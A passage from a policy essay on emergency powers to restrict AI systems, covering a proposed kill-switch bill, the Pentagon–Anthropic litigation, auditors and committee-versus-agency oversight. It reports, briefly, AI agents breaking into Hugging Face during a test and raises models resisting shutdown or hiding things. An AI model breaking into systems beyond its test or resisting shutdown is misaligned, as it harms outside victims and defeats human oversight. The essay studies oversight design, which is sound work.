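The bill's triggers fit the incidents of 2026 poorly. They exclude behaviour during structured tests, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. MINT Research concludes that this hack, which prompted the bill, would not necessarily have triggered the department's powers. The exclusion has a good purpose, because companies will run fewer tests if every bad result risks an emergency order. But it should end when a system leaves the test environment, because a victim outside gets no benefit from the experiment.

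Lieu's announcement also cites the Fable case, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". But that case was about people misusing a model that had neither resisted shutdown nor hidden anything. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, so the case might still count. If the department read that definition broadly, almost any successful bypass would qualify, and the department would have nearly as much freedom as Commerce had in June.

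Disobeying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from AI, so it would have to obey. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could pay the maximum fine with less than 15% of that. It might decide to pay for a few weeks if it thought a rival was about to overtake it. A fine based on revenue, like the European one, would avoid this problem.

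Some critics object to the choice of department, whose cybersecurity agency would hold the power but had no confirmed director when the bill appeared. Others fear that a politicised department would use shutdown orders against companies it dislikes. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in the Commerce Department. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

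Hassabis's proposal concentrates on release, so it leaves the same gap in oversight of internal use as most company committees do. But his organisation would have a permanent staff of experts, which a body needs if it is to use an emergency power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stockbrokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to that commission and then to a federal court, so a body modelled on FINRA would have a supervisor from the start. Industry funding could still make it too lenient, for the same reasons that apply to a company committee's budget.

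California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends emergency orders and independent auditors. The two would work well together, because an agency whose auditors already knew a system could check a reported concern within a day or two. The Commerce Department, by contrast, acted in June on concerns that another company had brought to senior officials. A state order could also conflict with a federal one, much as two Californian agencies took conflicting approaches to Cruise's cars.

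### What courts can check

American courts have tested how far a government may go against an AI company in a separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to drop them. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits.

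President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3.47 that afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

Six months later, a federal judge in the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after taking two of the three measures. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model. The judge also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the measures took effect.

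In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the judges voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The majority accepted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would work when needed. They saw the exclusion as a response to a refused contract term rather than to Anthropic's opinions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

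The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the California case was mostly about a sweeping punishment, while the Washington case was about what the Pentagon itself would use. Even the California judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The law in the Washington case requires the head of the agency to state in writing, before acting, that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Any emergency power over AI could include the same requirement. In June, it would have obliged Lutnick to explain why Anthropic could not simply block cybersecurity requests. The requirement works only if judges examine the explanation closely, and they tend to defer to the government on national security.

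Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited six months to win in California, while the June order lasted less than three weeks. A court can discourage future unlawful orders, but it will rarely protect a company from the current one unless a judge can suspend it within days.

### Auditors, legislatures and published reasons

Outside auditors can examine a decision sooner than a court can. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, relies on them. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

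The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to check against. They could use that month to find out which systems each company is running and who can stop them. Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the usual risk that the auditor will be lenient in order to be hired again. Having auditors report to an oversight committee or the government at the same time as to management would help. An auditor who found that a committee never heard about serious alerts could then tell the committee directly.

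Voluntary access can also end without much notice. ITPro reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had taken part in Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an overseer with only voluntary access cannot require the company to explain its decision.

Legislatures are better at setting rules for overseers than at checking individual decisions. A single member of Congress cannot force a company to hand over its logs, as Casar found after the Hugging Face hack. Congress as a whole could require an agency to report every emergency order within a week, and could make the power to issue those orders expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would give officials a reason to use the power carefully.

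When an overseer publishes its reasons, other overseers such as courts, auditors and journalists can compare them with what happened. In 2026 neither side did this. The public read the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The fact that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed two releases came out only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Security is a fair reason to delay publishing some details, since a full account of a bypass would help attackers before the developer had fixed it. The overseer could publish the type of danger and the restriction within days, and the technical details after the fix.

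### Political orders and captive committees

People who distrust governments with these powers can point to the California ruling, in which a judge found that officials had used national security as a pretext to punish a critic. The June order applied to the same company, Anthropic, and came less than four months after that punishment began, which led to speculation that the government was targeting it. The evidence for a political motive in June is weaker, because the government had a specific technical report, asked OpenAI to limit a model too, and lifted the order once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

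A government can also threaten restrictions to get what it wants. In February the Pentagon threatened to exclude Anthropic unless the company removed limits on Claude. The Pentagon was both a customer for Claude and a judge of it. An agency negotiating to buy a system should therefore have no say in whether that system is safe enough for others to use.

People who distrust company committees also have evidence. OpenAI let its tests continue after two serious alerts. Its safety committee works largely out of public view, even though the agreements with the attorneys general protect it better than most. A committee that escaped all outside control might itself become dangerous, as the one in *AI 2027* does.

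An unfair order is easier to notice than a committee's mistake in letting a system keep running. The company knows about the order at once, and its lawyers and customers will complain, but there may be nobody to complain about the committee's mistake until the harm has happened. This is a reason to let either body impose a restriction. Doing so would cause more false alarms, though a quick outside review can reduce them.

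Some invented figures show by how much. The five-member committee from the earlier example catches 68% of dangerous systems and restricts 6% of safe ones. Suppose a government agency knows less and has political motives of its own, so that it catches 50% of dangers and restricts 15% of safe systems. Independent experts then review the agency's orders within a few days. They confirm 90% of the justified ones and 20% of the unjustified ones. If the committee and the agency make independent mistakes, the results are as follows:

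| Who can impose a restriction | Dangerous systems restricted | Safe systems restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 68% | 6% |
| Both must agree | 34% | 1% |
| Either one | 84% | 20% |
| Either one, with expert review of the agency's orders | 82% | 9% |

Here the review removes more than half of the mistaken restrictions and gives up hardly any protection. The benefit would shrink if the committee and the agency relied on the same company reports, because they would miss the same dangers. It would also shrink if the government could choose the reviewers. Giving reviewers fixed terms and having others share in appointing them would help keep them independent. The reviewers would also need to be ready before an order arrives, since the Commerce Department and Anthropic took more than two weeks to settle the June case without them.
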